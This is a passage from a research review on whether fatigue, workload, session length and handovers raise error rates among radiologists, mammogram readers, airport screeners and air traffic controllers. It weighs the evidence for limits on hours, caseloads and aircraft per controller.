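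The laboratory figures could be too high or too low for clinical work. Readers of a test set expect to find abnormalities, and they know no patient will suffer if they miss one. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton argue that behavior on such sets doesn't carry over reliably to the clinic. The large English breast-screening trial took place in the clinic, but its batches of about 35 mammograms took much less than a working day to read.

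### Are radiologists worse at night?

The largest loss in the table came after a night shift. If the same model holds, a drop in AUC from 0.926 to 0.806 would lower the catch rate from 78% to 48% at a 10% false alarm rate. The test had 12 readers, so the true loss could be much smaller. It also can't separate the effect of shift length from the effects of lost sleep or time of day.

Patel and colleagues studied actual night work by 32 radiologists on fellowships (further specialist training) reading body CT scans. Most made more errors on night assignments than on day ones, and the error rate was highest in the second half of the night. The team suspected the body clock as a cause, because the nights were less busy than the days and the schedules complied with US training rules on duty hours and fatigue.

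Ten of the 32 fellows made fewer errors at night. Some of them were probably lucky, because about 16 of the 32 would have done better at night by chance if the hour made no difference to anyone. A department would need each person's results over many more nights to know who can safely work those hours and should be exempt from a limit on night work.

The teleradiology rates by time of day in the previous section come from a much larger study, *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), which compared preliminary reports on 5,883,980 examinations with the hospitals' final reports. For advanced scans, major discrepancies rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, or 8 more per 10,000 scans. The paper's risk ratio of 0.66 for day against night is consistent with those rates.

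Its result for common scans is harder to accept. The paper gives a risk ratio of 0.57, which would mean daytime reading cuts the risk by 43%. But the raw rates are 0.13% and 0.14%, and their ratio is at least 0.86 even allowing for rounding. Statistical adjustment might explain the gap, but the adjustment would have to be very large, so the raw rates are the safer guide. Neither comparison shows how long each radiologist had been working, and patients who need an advanced scan at 3 a.m. may be sicker than those who have one at noon.

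*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that senior radiologists at a Chinese hospital did not correct a larger share of junior radiologists' reports at night than by day. The junior radiologists had at least 24 hours of rest before each night shift, while those on day shifts had no special rest. Junior radiologists also handled fewer reports per hour at night (20.2) than by day (26.1).

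The lighter load alone doesn't explain this result. The night shift handled 30.1 reports an hour before 2 a.m., and the day shift handled 30.3 in its first three hours, but the correction rate was 22.9% at night and 28.9% by day. The rate also fell later in each shift, to 22.2% by day and 19.0% at night, although fatigue should have raised it. But the hourly load fell too, most of all after 2 a.m., when it dropped to 10.3 reports.

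Rest may have helped, but the seniors who made the corrections were also on shift, and they may have grown tired and let more mistakes through. The correction rate would then fall even if the reports got no better. Differences between people add to the uncertainty, because seniors corrected more than half of one junior's reports and less than a tenth of another's. Patel's fellows made more errors at night even though their nights were also less busy and their schedules followed fatigue rules, so a lighter load and planned rest don't reliably prevent the increase.

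### Which limits would these results support?

Sokolovskaya's result supports a minimum time that stops radiologists from reading scans in half their normal time, but not a minimum near the average. In the colonography study, a normal scan took 17.4 minutes at one center and 34.6 at the other, so a 20-minute minimum would slow most readings at the first and hardly affect the second. Basing the minimum on each radiologist's own pace would solve that, but it would give the lowest minimums to the fastest radiologists, including careless ones.

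The fatigue studies support shorter shifts more clearly for trainees than for experienced radiologists. They don't show whether eight hours is better than ten, because Krupinski tested readers only at the start and end of the day. The studies equally support scheduling the hardest scans early in a shift, which needs no extra staff. Hourly breaks reduce radiologists' eye strain, but it is unknown whether they also prevent missed findings.

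Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping advanced scans for the daytime when they can wait, which is the best-supported rule for nights. If the hour itself causes the difference, moving 10,000 such scans from night to day would prevent about eight major discrepancies. The figures for common scans give little reason to move them, and emergencies can't wait.

A minimum time per scan also conflicts with a limit on hours. A radiologist who reads 50 scans at ten minutes each works for 8 hours and 20 minutes. If a minimum time makes each scan take 16% longer, the same list takes 9 hours and 40 minutes. Unless a colleague takes some of the scans, the radiologist reads the last ones close to the point where the teleradiologists' errors peaked.

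## Does accuracy fall during a long run of screening cases?

Breast screening shows changes within a session more clearly than tests before and after a day's work, because readers go through long lists of similar cases and software records the time and outcome of each decision. In England, the longer readers went without a break, the faster they worked and the fewer women they recalled. The number of cancers they found did not fall significantly over 200 cases, while a Norwegian study found a small fall. Both results are roughly what we would expect if readers became more reluctant to flag a case but could still tell cancers from healthy tissue equally well.

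### Starting from the other end of the list

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and both normally go through a batch of about 35 women in the same order. If readers tire, both will be least accurate on the same women, those at the end of the batch. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a nearly free remedy, having the second reader go through the batch in reverse order.

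The trial ran at 46 screening centers and included 1,194,147 women. Each time a reader opened a new batch, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forward, both in reverse, only the first in reverse, or only the second in reverse. Some control batches ran in reverse for both readers so that nobody could tell a batch's group from its direction.

Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The groups also had nearly the same rates of recall (4.14% and 4.17%) and disagreement between readers (3.43% and 3.48%). Reversing the order didn't help in the first and last five cases of a batch, where the two readers' alertness should differ most, or at the 16 centers that hid the first reader's decision from the second.

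The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval rules out a gain that large. But the trial is a weak test of whether individual readers tire. Suppose each reader catches 85% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 75% in the second, and that the two miss cancers independently. If they read the batch in the same order, they both miss 2.25% of cancers in the first half and 6.25% in the second, or 4.25% overall. If they read it in opposite orders, they both miss 3.75% throughout. If ten women in every 1,000 have cancer, reversing one reader's order would find only one more cancer per 20,000 women. That gain is far too small for the trial to detect, so it could have missed a ten-point drop in each reader's catch rate.

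### Up to 200 cases without a break

A better test is to follow each reader's decisions through a session. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, using the trial's records for 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers joined these batches into longer runs and counted cases since the reader's last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. Screening had found 8,761 cancers, and three years of follow-up identified another 2,046, so the researchers could estimate the proportion of cancers caught as well as the number.

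The fitted values below come from the appendix to *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*. They begin at the second case because the software couldn't show how long the first one took.

| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 7.08 | 73.7 seconds |
| 40 | 3.99% | 6.96 | 64.0 seconds |
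| 100 | 3.69% | 6.75 | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.43 | 55.1 seconds |

Most readers took more than two hours to finish a run of 200 cases. By the end, they recalled 30% fewer women than at the start and spent 25% less time on each case. Neither the number of cancers found nor the catch rate changed significantly.

The fitted number of cancers found falls by 9% over the run, but the trend is not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The estimate also depends on the minimum length of a break. With a minimum of 10 minutes, the number rises by 3%, and with a minimum of an hour, it falls by 4%. The study therefore rules out a collapse in performance, but a modest loss remains possible.

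Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that the lower recall rate would spare 28,400 women a year from unnecessary tests in a program that screens two million. That figure compares the start of a run with the 200th case, and no program could have every case read at that later point. The same comparison would give about 1,300 fewer cancers found, although the true number could be zero.

This analysis is observational, so the women at the end of a list might have differed from those at the start. The trial's reversed batches provide a check, because women near the end of the list for a reader going forward were near the start for a reader going in reverse. Recall fell as the session went on in both directions. The published comparison covers only the first 60 of the 200 cases in a batch.

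Readers who choose long sessions might also work fast and recall few women. Their decisions would then make up more of the late positions, and average recall and reading time would fall even if no individual reader changed. To test this, the researchers looked only at runs that reached a given length, so that the same readers contributed to the early and late positions. Recall and reading time still fell. However, this check does not account for readers' freedom to stop. Someone who felt tired after 80 cases could take a break, so the 200-case runs probably came from readers who felt able to continue.

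### A shift in the decision threshold

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that Wolfe and others developed for the prevalence effect. In this account, as a run goes on, readers demand more evidence because their decision threshold rises and stop searching sooner because their quitting threshold falls, while d′ stays the same.

Laboratory studies offer some support. According to the review *The vigilance decrement*, people on monitoring tasks tend to become less able to tell targets from non-targets when events come quickly. When events come slowly, they tend only to need stronger evidence before reporting a target. Mammograms, at about one a minute, are slow by the standards of those experiments.

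Breaks partly reverse the shift. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day's first run, and 4.7% at the start of runs that followed any break of 20 minutes or more, an average that includes those first runs. Their threshold for recall was also lower after a break of more than 12 hours than after one of less than an hour. Perhaps the memory of a long series of healthy women takes time to fade, but the study didn't test this.

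Adaptation of the visual system to normal tissue could also explain the fall in false alarms. *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening* (Abbey, Bandos and colleagues, 2024) describes this adaptation as a potential benefit of reading in batches. Such adaptation should raise d′, but the English data show no clear rise.

Even a pure threshold shift should make readers miss some cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall so readily that the women they stop recalling late in a run are nearly all healthy, but the standard bell-curve model still predicts a loss. First readers found about 73% of the cancers detected at screening or in the next three years, and over a run the share of healthy women they recalled fell from about 4.0% to 2.6%. If d′ stays fixed, a fall of that size in false alarms lowers the catch rate from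 73% to about 66%. This 9% relative loss matches the fall in the fitted number of cancers found, though the match may be luck because the fitted number is so uncertain.

### The Norwegian result

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 148 radiologists who made 2,937,312 readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. The estimated share of cancers caught was 88.6% at the tenth case after a break of at least 15 minutes, 86.9% at the 100th and 84.8% at the 200th. False alarms also fell, from about 5.2% of readings of healthy women at the tenth case to 3.8% at the 200th. If the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (d′) had stayed the same, a higher threshold for flagging cases that produced this drop in false alarms would have lowered the catch rate to 85.5%. A threshold shift could therefore account for most of the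 decline.

In the Norwegian study, cancers found per 1,000 readings fell by about 10%, from 4.0 at the tenth case to 3.6 at the 200th. The English estimate was a 9% fall. Only the Norwegian fall was statistically significant, but the Norwegian study also had more data, with 12,464 correct cancer readings against 7,715.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses that the English one doesn't. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it left out cancers that both missed, and its catch rates are too high. The order of cases was also biased. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three cases of a batch and 3.8 after the 66th, probably because colleagues had told them about suspicious cases and they read those first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their model, but if radiologists also moved suspicious cases into the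 next few positions, fewer cancers would remain for the end of the batch, and those might be harder to see.

Median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues attribute only 17% of the fall in correct cancer readings to faster reading.

### Longer sessions at an airport

European Union rules limit airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) compared this limit with sessions of up to 60 minutes in a four-month study at one airport. They assigned screeners at random and then analyzed the 19 in the 20-minute group and 22 in the 60-minute group who had completed at least eight sessions. The airport's software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into about 2% of the X-ray images. Screeners caught 85.7% of these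 threats with the 20-minute limit and 85.5% with the 60-minute limit.

The groups' session lengths differed by less than the limits suggest, averaging 20.8 and 34.7 minutes. The study also had too few screeners to rule out a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) likewise found no difference between people who took breaks and people who didn't in an hour-long laboratory test.

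A screener's pace seems to matter more than the length of the session. In the longer airport sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when screeners inspected many images per minute. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, while at slower speeds it held steady. But images per minute depends on the screener's own haste as well as the length of the queue, so neither study shows that a rate cap would have prevented the fall.

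### How long should a run be?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggested batches of up to 60 cases in 2016, Backmann and colleagues suggested 60–70, and the 2024 analysis recommended letting readers examine up to 200 in a row if they wish. None of the three studies compared readers with and without such a limit.

The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of what a limit could achieve. If radiologists took a break after every 60 cases instead of every 200, and each break restored them completely, the average catch rate would rise from 86.9% to 88.2%, judging by the estimates for the middle of each run. Radiologists would catch one more cancer in every 16,000 readings but also raise nearly 100 more false alarms. The English data suggest that short breaks restore readers only partly, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

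These studies provide less evidence about a daily volume cap. The closest evidence comes from a version of the English analysis that ignored breaks of less than eight hours, so it counted cases from the start of the working day. The number of cancers found was 2% lower at the 200th case than at the second, with a range from a 12% fall to an 8% rise. A cap well below 200 mammograms a day would therefore be hard to justify by its effect on the catch rate. The researchers left out all cases after the 200th, and they had no record of what other work readers had done that day.

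The English readers also had advantages that other reviewers may lack. They had to read at least 5,000 cases a year to qualify, and they chose their own pace and breaks. A second reader checked every case and could catch cancers the first had missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, reports that second readers raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698. The English results may not apply to a novice working alone on a queue that someone else controls.

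Other types of scan may also call for shorter runs. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of British screening staff, found that overall accuracy tended to fall when readers read more than 50 scans in a batch. Each of these scans contains more images than a mammogram. Backmann and colleagues also cite laboratory sessions in which readers caught fewer abnormalities as they worked through 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest scans, but not as they worked through 27–50 mammograms. There appears to be no published reply disputing the 2024 analysis.

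If it is mainly readers' threshold that changes during a run, a screening program could also try to correct it directly, for instance by showing readers how their recall rate has drifted since the start of the session. This would take less time away from reading than extra breaks, but both would increase false alarms.

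## Do controllers make more errors when they handle more aircraft?

US air traffic controllers have made more recorded errors per flight at busier facilities and on busier days. Most recorded errors still happened in light or moderate traffic, probably because controllers spend most of their time working in those conditions. It is much less clear that busy controllers miss a larger share of potential conflicts, since more aircraft also create more conflicts to spot.

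### What counted as an operational error

Three kinds of US facility keep aircraft apart. Towers handle takeoffs, landings and nearby traffic. Radar approach facilities (TRACONs) handle aircraft climbing from or descending toward airports, and en route centers handle the rest of the flight. A center divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. The controller accepts each aircraft from a neighboring sector, gives the pilot headings, speeds and altitudes, checks that the pilot repeats them correctly, and passes the aircraft on. In quiet periods, a supervisor can combine two sectors or positions under one controller and split them again when traffic increases.

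In the 1990s, an operational error in en route airspace meant that two aircraft were less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet at high altitude). *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports 430 such errors at en route centers in 1993, or about one for every 86,000 aircraft handled. In a sample of 1,053 en route errors from 1988–91, only 15 brought aircraft within half a mile and 500 feet of each other.

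The number of recorded errors also depended on how closely a facility was monitored. From the mid-1980s, software known as the "snitch patch" alerted a manager at en route centers whenever aircraft lost separation. Towers and TRACONs relied on people to report errors, including their own. In 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited the New York TRACON for 45 days. The statistical model in Seelhorst and Hansen's *Temporal Analysis of Operational Errors at Air Traffic Control Facilities* implies that the facility recorded about 46 times as many errors during the audit as it otherwise would have.

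In June 2007, the FAA began grading errors by how much of the required separation the aircraft had kept. If the aircraft kept at least 90%, the event was called a "proximity event" and no longer counted as an error. Seelhorst and Hansen applied the new grades to the whole period and found that TRACONs reported about 90% more losses of separation after the change, other things equal. Controllers probably became more willing to report minor events once they no longer risked a penalty.

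The FAA has since moved to Mandatory Occurrence Reports and a voluntary program for controllers. Both appear in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington. Counts from before and after these changes are not comparable.

### Why most errors happen in ordinary traffic

Schroeder's *The Loss of Prescribed Separation between Aircraft* (1982) found that 40–50% of errors occurred under moderate workload. Since 1965, the share of errors had fallen under heavy workload and risen under light workload. Kinney and colleagues (1977) and Stager and Hameluck (1990) also found more errors under light and moderate workloads than under heavy ones.

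The same pattern appears in Schroeder and Nye's study of 2,048 errors at en route centers in 1985–88, published in Rodgers's *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control Centers* (1993). About 25% of the errors occurred when traffic complexity was below average, 39% when it was average and 36% when it was above average. Controllers were handling nine aircraft on average.

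These figures don't show that heavy traffic is safer, because the studies counted errors but not the hours controllers worked at each traffic level. Suppose a center's controllers work 100,000 hours a year, divided as follows.

| | Light traffic | Moderate traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft handled at once | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Controller-hours | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 12 | 12 | 8 |
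| Share of all errors | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Errors per 10,000 controller-hours | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Errors per 100,000 aircraft-hours | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Possible pairs of aircraft | 10 | 45 | 190 |
| Errors per million pair-hours | 20 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

Three quarters of the errors happen in light or moderate traffic, although errors are four times as frequent per hour in heavy traffic as in light traffic. In the last rows, the error rate per aircraft is the same at all three traffic levels, and the rate per pair of aircraft is lowest in heavy traffic. Since a conflict involves two aircraft, the rate per pair is the closest of these measures to a miss rate. Depending on the measure, the same invented center could support a claim that busy controllers are more dangerous, equally safe or better at their work.

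Schroeder and Nye found a weak correlation (0.11) between the type of error controllers made and the number of aircraft they had relative to their center's norm. When controllers had far more aircraft than usual for their center, mistakes in entering or updating flight data contributed to 37% of errors, compared with 16% when they had far fewer. This doesn't contradict the older studies, because the study can't show whether errors became more frequent. Every case in the data was an error, and Schroeder and Nye noted that they lacked data on how much time controllers spent at each workload.

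Errors weren't much more severe in heavier traffic, either. In a second study in the same volume, Rodgers and Nye expected more severe errors under heavier workloads. Controllers were handling an average of 8.5 aircraft during moderate errors and 8.35 during minor ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The complexity ratings are unreliable. An investigator assigned them on a five-point scale after each error, usually with little or no training in what the rating should include. Traffic rated "easy" involved up to 13 aircraft, and traffic rated "complex" involved as few as 5.

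### Errors per flight and per pair of aircraft

Seelhorst and Hansen's study is more informative because it compares errors with traffic on all days, including those without an error. They analyzed 1,798 errors at 16 large TRACONs from October 2004 to June 2009, using a model of the form

expected errors = k × trafficᵇ

where traffic is the facility's flights that day and k allows for weather, season and other factors. If b is 1, errors rise in proportion to traffic and the risk per flight stays the same. If b is 2, twice the traffic brings four times the errors and twice the risk per flight. Their estimate for TRACONs was 2.04, and for en route centers it was slightly above 2.

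A value near 2 is expected if controllers are no worse on busy days. Among n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict. If controllers overlook a constant share of conflicts, errors also quadruple. Less traffic would still make each flight safer, but mainly by creating fewer conflicts. Scans on a radiologist's worklist and most requests in an approval queue don't interact this way, so the benefit of a load limit in air traffic control may not carry over to them.

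The small margin of error understates the uncertainty in this estimate. The estimate was only 1.31 before Seelhorst and Hansen adjusted for differences between ordinary TRACONs and four that each serve several large airports. It also combines comparisons between days with comparisons between facilities, which may differ in layout and in how readily their staff report errors. Most importantly, it is based on each facility's total daily traffic. A busy facility can open more positions, so its individual controllers may not handle more aircraft.

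The same gap weakens the main conclusion of an FAA review, Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues' *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (2006). They examined 154 documents from 1960–2005 (159, according to the review's main text) and 222 initiatives to reduce errors, and concluded that national traffic was the most important determinant of the number of errors. But as national traffic grew, the number of aircraft in a sector at the time of an error stayed about the same. From 1985 to 1988, for example, traffic at en route centers rose by 11%, while the average number of aircraft at the time of an error fell from 9.6 to 8.7. National traffic can grow because quiet hours fill up or centers open more sectors, so its link with errors is poor evidence for limiting how many aircraft one person handles.

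Little of the reviewed research could establish causes. Only 9% of the documents described experiments, and none of those measured operational errors as an outcome. The team also found little documentation to support claims that the 222 initiatives had worked.

Splitting a sector can reduce a controller's load, but smaller sectors don't have fewer errors per flight. In an analysis of 1999–2003 data described in the review, the smaller half of en route sectors handled 52% of the traffic and had 64% of the errors, or about 64% more errors per flight than the larger half. This may just be because small sectors lie in more crowded airspace. However, the National Research Council warns that shrinking a sector increases coordination between controllers and leaves each of them less time to build a mental picture of the traffic.

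Recent evidence adds little. Li, Kearney and colleagues (2021), in *The Analysis of Occurrences Associated with Air Traffic Volume*, compared 153 safety events at a European provider in 2019 with a traffic volume of 962,328 and with 57 controllers' ratings of their own alertness. They concluded that fatigue was not the main factor and that high traffic could demand more attention than a controller has. But their test, a correlation between traffic and events, has the same flaw as comparing whole shifts in radiology. No analysis since 2015 appears to report errors per controller-hour at different numbers of aircraft, the figure needed to set a load limit.

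### What controllers lose track of as traffic builds

Endsley and Rodgers instead tested what controllers notice. Twenty experienced controllers at the Atlanta en route center watched re-creations of 14 real errors, built from radar and radio recordings. Four controllers watched each one. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and as it occurred. At each stop the screen went blank, and the controllers marked the aircraft they remembered on an empty map and answered questions about them.

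Controllers placed 67% of the aircraft from memory on average. For those they remembered, they gave the correct altitude 60% of the time, the correct heading 48% and the correct speed 28%. They identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not yet finished carrying out an instruction.

Controllers remembered a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic increased, and the share fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten. The number of aircraft accounted for a third of the variation in that share but had no detectable effect on whether controllers recognized a conflict. This suggests that they gave up less important details to protect the main task.

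However, controllers mostly recognized conflicts too late to prevent them. Across the re-creations, they named the two conflicting aircraft in about 84% of viewings when the error occurred, but in only about 11% two minutes earlier. The paper's overall figure of 86% for separation problems therefore seems to describe recognition at the time of the error. Some conflicts may not have been visible two minutes earlier because the original controller had not yet given the instruction that caused them.

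Controllers rated the workload higher when the error occurred than two minutes before, although the number of aircraft had not increased. Seeing a conflict develop can make a situation feel demanding, so the error may have caused the higher rating. Ratings made after an error could be inflated for the same reason.

The re-creations had more traffic than usual for the center, and the controllers only watched. In a separate study by Mogford and Tansley, trainees, who had less experience than the controllers, gave the correct altitude 73% of the time and the correct speed 53% of the time while directing simulated traffic. Endsley and Rodgers took this as a warning about automation that would turn controllers into passive monitors.

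An experiment with trainees comes closer to measuring errors directly. In *Student Air Traffic Controllers' performance under conditions of increased workload*, students at first made mostly procedural mistakes, then began making errors in separating aircraft as the workload increased. Time on the task increased too, so either could have caused the separation errors.

### Can too little traffic cause errors?

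A controller with little to do may become bored, check the screen less often and react slowly when a conflict develops, a problem known as underload. The National Research Council treats this as a real risk and cites the psychologist David Hopkin's complaint that researchers have neglected it in favor of overload. In one of the errors that Endsley and Rodgers re-created, the controller had only two aircraft in the sector and misjudged how fast they were climbing and closing on each other.

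Such cases are evidence that errors happen in quiet traffic, but not that quiet traffic causes them. The large share of errors under light workload is equally weak evidence, because the invented center has the same pattern without any underload. Controllers' own reports also give the idea little support. Jones and Endsley studied 33 incidents from a voluntary reporting system and found 17 cases in which a controller had failed to monitor available information. Of these, they attributed nine to distraction, three to high workload and two to poor vigilance. The sample is tiny, and controllers may be more willing to report being busy than being bored.

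A lull after a busy period may be riskier than steady light traffic. In an analysis of 52 errors described in the FAA review, traffic had already peaked in 61% of cases and had yet to peak in 30%. Controllers may relax too soon or be tired from the rush. But the analysts located the peak by comparing traffic in the half hour before each error with traffic in the half hour after it. If supervisors reduced traffic after an error, the peak would appear to have come before the error.

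Seelhorst and Hansen found that the risk per flight was lower on quieter days, which is also evidence against underload as a major cause of errors. Underload could still be a major cause, because a daily total can hide a few very quiet hours. A fair test would compare errors per flight in light and moderate traffic, with the same controllers working the same sectors.

### Combined positions and the 2025 collision near Washington

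On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. One controller was handling the airport's arrivals and departures as well as the helicopters passing through, which are normally separate jobs. An earlier supervisor had combined them at 3:40 p.m., five hours before the collision. The tower's procedures called for separate staffing until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays but let supervisors combine the positions earlier. The NTSB found that enough controllers were on duty to staff both positions.

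The controller had 10 aircraft on his frequency 13 minutes before the collision, 8 at 7 minutes before, and 12 in the last 90 seconds, including 5 helicopters. In the final two minutes he spent 60% of his time talking or listening to pilots. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, but that the traffic became manageable when a helicopter left. He would have asked for a second controller if two more aircraft had arrived.

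Within two seconds of an automated alert about the conflict, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. FAA rules called for a safety alert to both crews, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB suggests that he asked the question because it took less thought under pressure. Alerts were also common at this airport, and *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) raises the concern that controllers had become less sensitive to them.

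The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and impaired his performance, and that they should have been separate. A second controller would have taken the five helicopters and left him seven airplanes. The NTSB said only that separating the positions "might" have produced an earlier and more effective warning. It gave more prominence to other causes, including a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

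One accident can't show how much combining positions raises the risk unless we also know how often the tower had handled similar traffic with combined positions without a collision. Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the positions when helicopter traffic was light because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

The accident does show why it is risky to rely on people to notice when the load is too high. On a scale of 1 to 5, the supervisor rated the traffic's complexity 2, while the controller rated it 3 or 4 and his assistant rated it 4. The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief.

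A numerical limit would have removed that judgment, but only a low one would have helped. With a limit of ten aircraft, the tower would have had to split the positions within roughly three minutes of the collision, and the new controller would have taken over in the middle of the conflict. Errors are relatively common soon after a controller takes over a position. A limit of nine would have required the split about 13 minutes before the collision.

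## How do time on position, duty hours and staffing affect controllers' errors?

US controllers make about half of their recorded errors in the first 30 minutes after taking over a position, mostly because everyone who takes over works those minutes and few are still there two hours later. The risk of an error per minute is about the same early and late, so the figure is weak evidence of poor handovers. Tiredness from night work and short rest is a separate and more plausible danger, but the main US reviews cite no study showing that a change in controllers' hours reduced errors.

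### Errors by minutes on position

Errors cluster soon after a controller takes over a position, at towers, TRACONs and en route centers. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) cites an analysis in which each of the first three ten-minute intervals after a change of controller contained 15–18% of all errors. For years, researchers could not tell whether those minutes were riskier or whether controllers simply spent more of their time in them, because labor agreements kept the FAA from releasing records of how long controllers stayed on position when nothing went wrong, even for research.

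Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, finally obtained these records for six en route centers in 2006. They covered 1,397,206 turns on position, during which controllers made 290 errors. He calculated what he called a time-on-position probability for each ten-minute interval:

probability = errors in the interval ÷ controllers still on position when it begins

In the first ten minutes, for example, there were 52 errors in 1,397,206 turns, or 3.7 per 100,000. Between 60 and 70 minutes there were 26 errors, but only 510,628 turns lasted that long, so the rate was higher, at 5.1 per 100,000. The table groups his intervals into half hours.

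| Minutes on position | Errors | Share of errors | Turns still in progress at the start | Errors per 100,000 turns in each ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 145 | 50% | 1,397,206 | 3.8 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 29% | 1,035,214 | 3.3 |
| 60–90 | 47 | 16% | 510,628 | 4.1 |
| 90–120 | 11 | 4% | 160,713 | 3.4 |
| Over 120 | 2 | 1% | 46,872 | 4.3 |

The number of errors falls steeply with time on position, but the rate hardly moves. (The last rate is too high to compare with the others, because that interval has no upper limit and some turns must have run well past 130 minutes.)

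Bailey's data only weakly support his conclusion that controllers are most vulnerable when they have been on position longer, though one would expect this from fatigue. He points to a rise between 50 and 80 minutes and attributes 21 of the 65 errors in that period to something unusual about it. But he measured this excess against a base rate of 3 per 100,000, which is below the average of 3.7. At the average rate, controllers would have made about 57 errors in that period, and an excess of eight could easily be chance.

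The index slightly understates the risk late in a turn. It counts a controller who leaves one minute into an interval as having worked all ten minutes, and a larger share of controllers leave in each of the later intervals. If those who left worked half the interval on average, the rate was 3.9 in the first hour and 4.7 in the second, a rise of about 20%. With so few errors in the second hour, though, the true change could be anything from a 9% fall to a 60% rise.

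The paper also understates a controller's risk of making an error during a turn. Dividing 290 errors by all the turns gives 21 per 100,000, or one error in about 4,800 turns. The paper puts the risk at four in 100,000, a figure that AeroSafety World (2012) repeats, but that is the chance in each ten minutes.

None of these rates is adjusted for traffic. Controllers may stay on position longer when it is quiet, which would hide some of the effect of fatigue. They also tend to hand over for breaks when traffic is light, which would hide some of the risk of handovers. The rates could therefore look flat even if fatigue and handovers both make errors more likely.

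### What can go wrong at a handover

A controller who takes over a sector has to understand traffic that another controller has arranged. Bailey and colleagues describe an idealized handover, adapted from European research. The incoming controller recalls what the sector normally looks like, reads the latest notices, then studies the radar display and watches the outgoing controller work. During the spoken briefing, the incoming controller should learn the outgoing controller's plan, project it a few minutes ahead and look for conflicts that the outgoing controller didn't mention.

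An incoming controller who takes the shortcut of relying on a feel for the sector from past experience may take charge without realizing that the outgoing controller's plan required turning a particular aircraft within the next ten minutes. FAA procedure includes a checklist for the handover briefing and has the outgoing controller stay to check that nothing was missed, but Bailey and colleagues write that this check usually takes less than 30 seconds.

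A checklist can confirm that the outgoing controller mentioned an aircraft, but not that the incoming controller understood what to do about it. In the few errors where details of the briefing problem were recorded, incoming controllers failed to use information they had been given about as often as outgoing controllers left something out (36% and 38% of the recorded problems). In the first ten minutes, unused information was the more common problem, by nine cases to five.

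It is hard to say how many errors faulty handovers cause. Investigators marked the relief briefing as a cause in 455 (23%) of the 1,965 en route errors that Bailey and colleagues studied, but the written account of the incident mentioned the briefing in only 74 of those 455. The 455 errors were also spread over time on position in much the same way as errors in general, and about four in five happened after the first ten minutes. Some bad briefings may take a while to lead to an error, but investigators may also have marked the briefing as a cause without much evidence.

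The data also don't fit well with the idea that early errors come from an incomplete mental picture. In 70% of the errors, the controller had failed to notice or understand something on the radar display, or to predict how it would develop. Only 18% of these failures came in the first ten minutes, and they then declined gradually, as errors in general did. If controllers who had just taken over were especially likely to have a poor picture, the failures should have been more concentrated at the start.

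Bailey tried to estimate how many errors handovers cause by comparing error rates in controllers' first and second ten minutes on position. He attributed 27% of the errors in the first ten minutes to the handover, but he used rates rounded to 4 and 3 per 100,000. The unrounded rates, 3.7 and 3.4, reduce the share to about 9%, or four or five errors in a year at six large centers. This estimate leaves out handover mistakes that caused errors after the first ten minutes.

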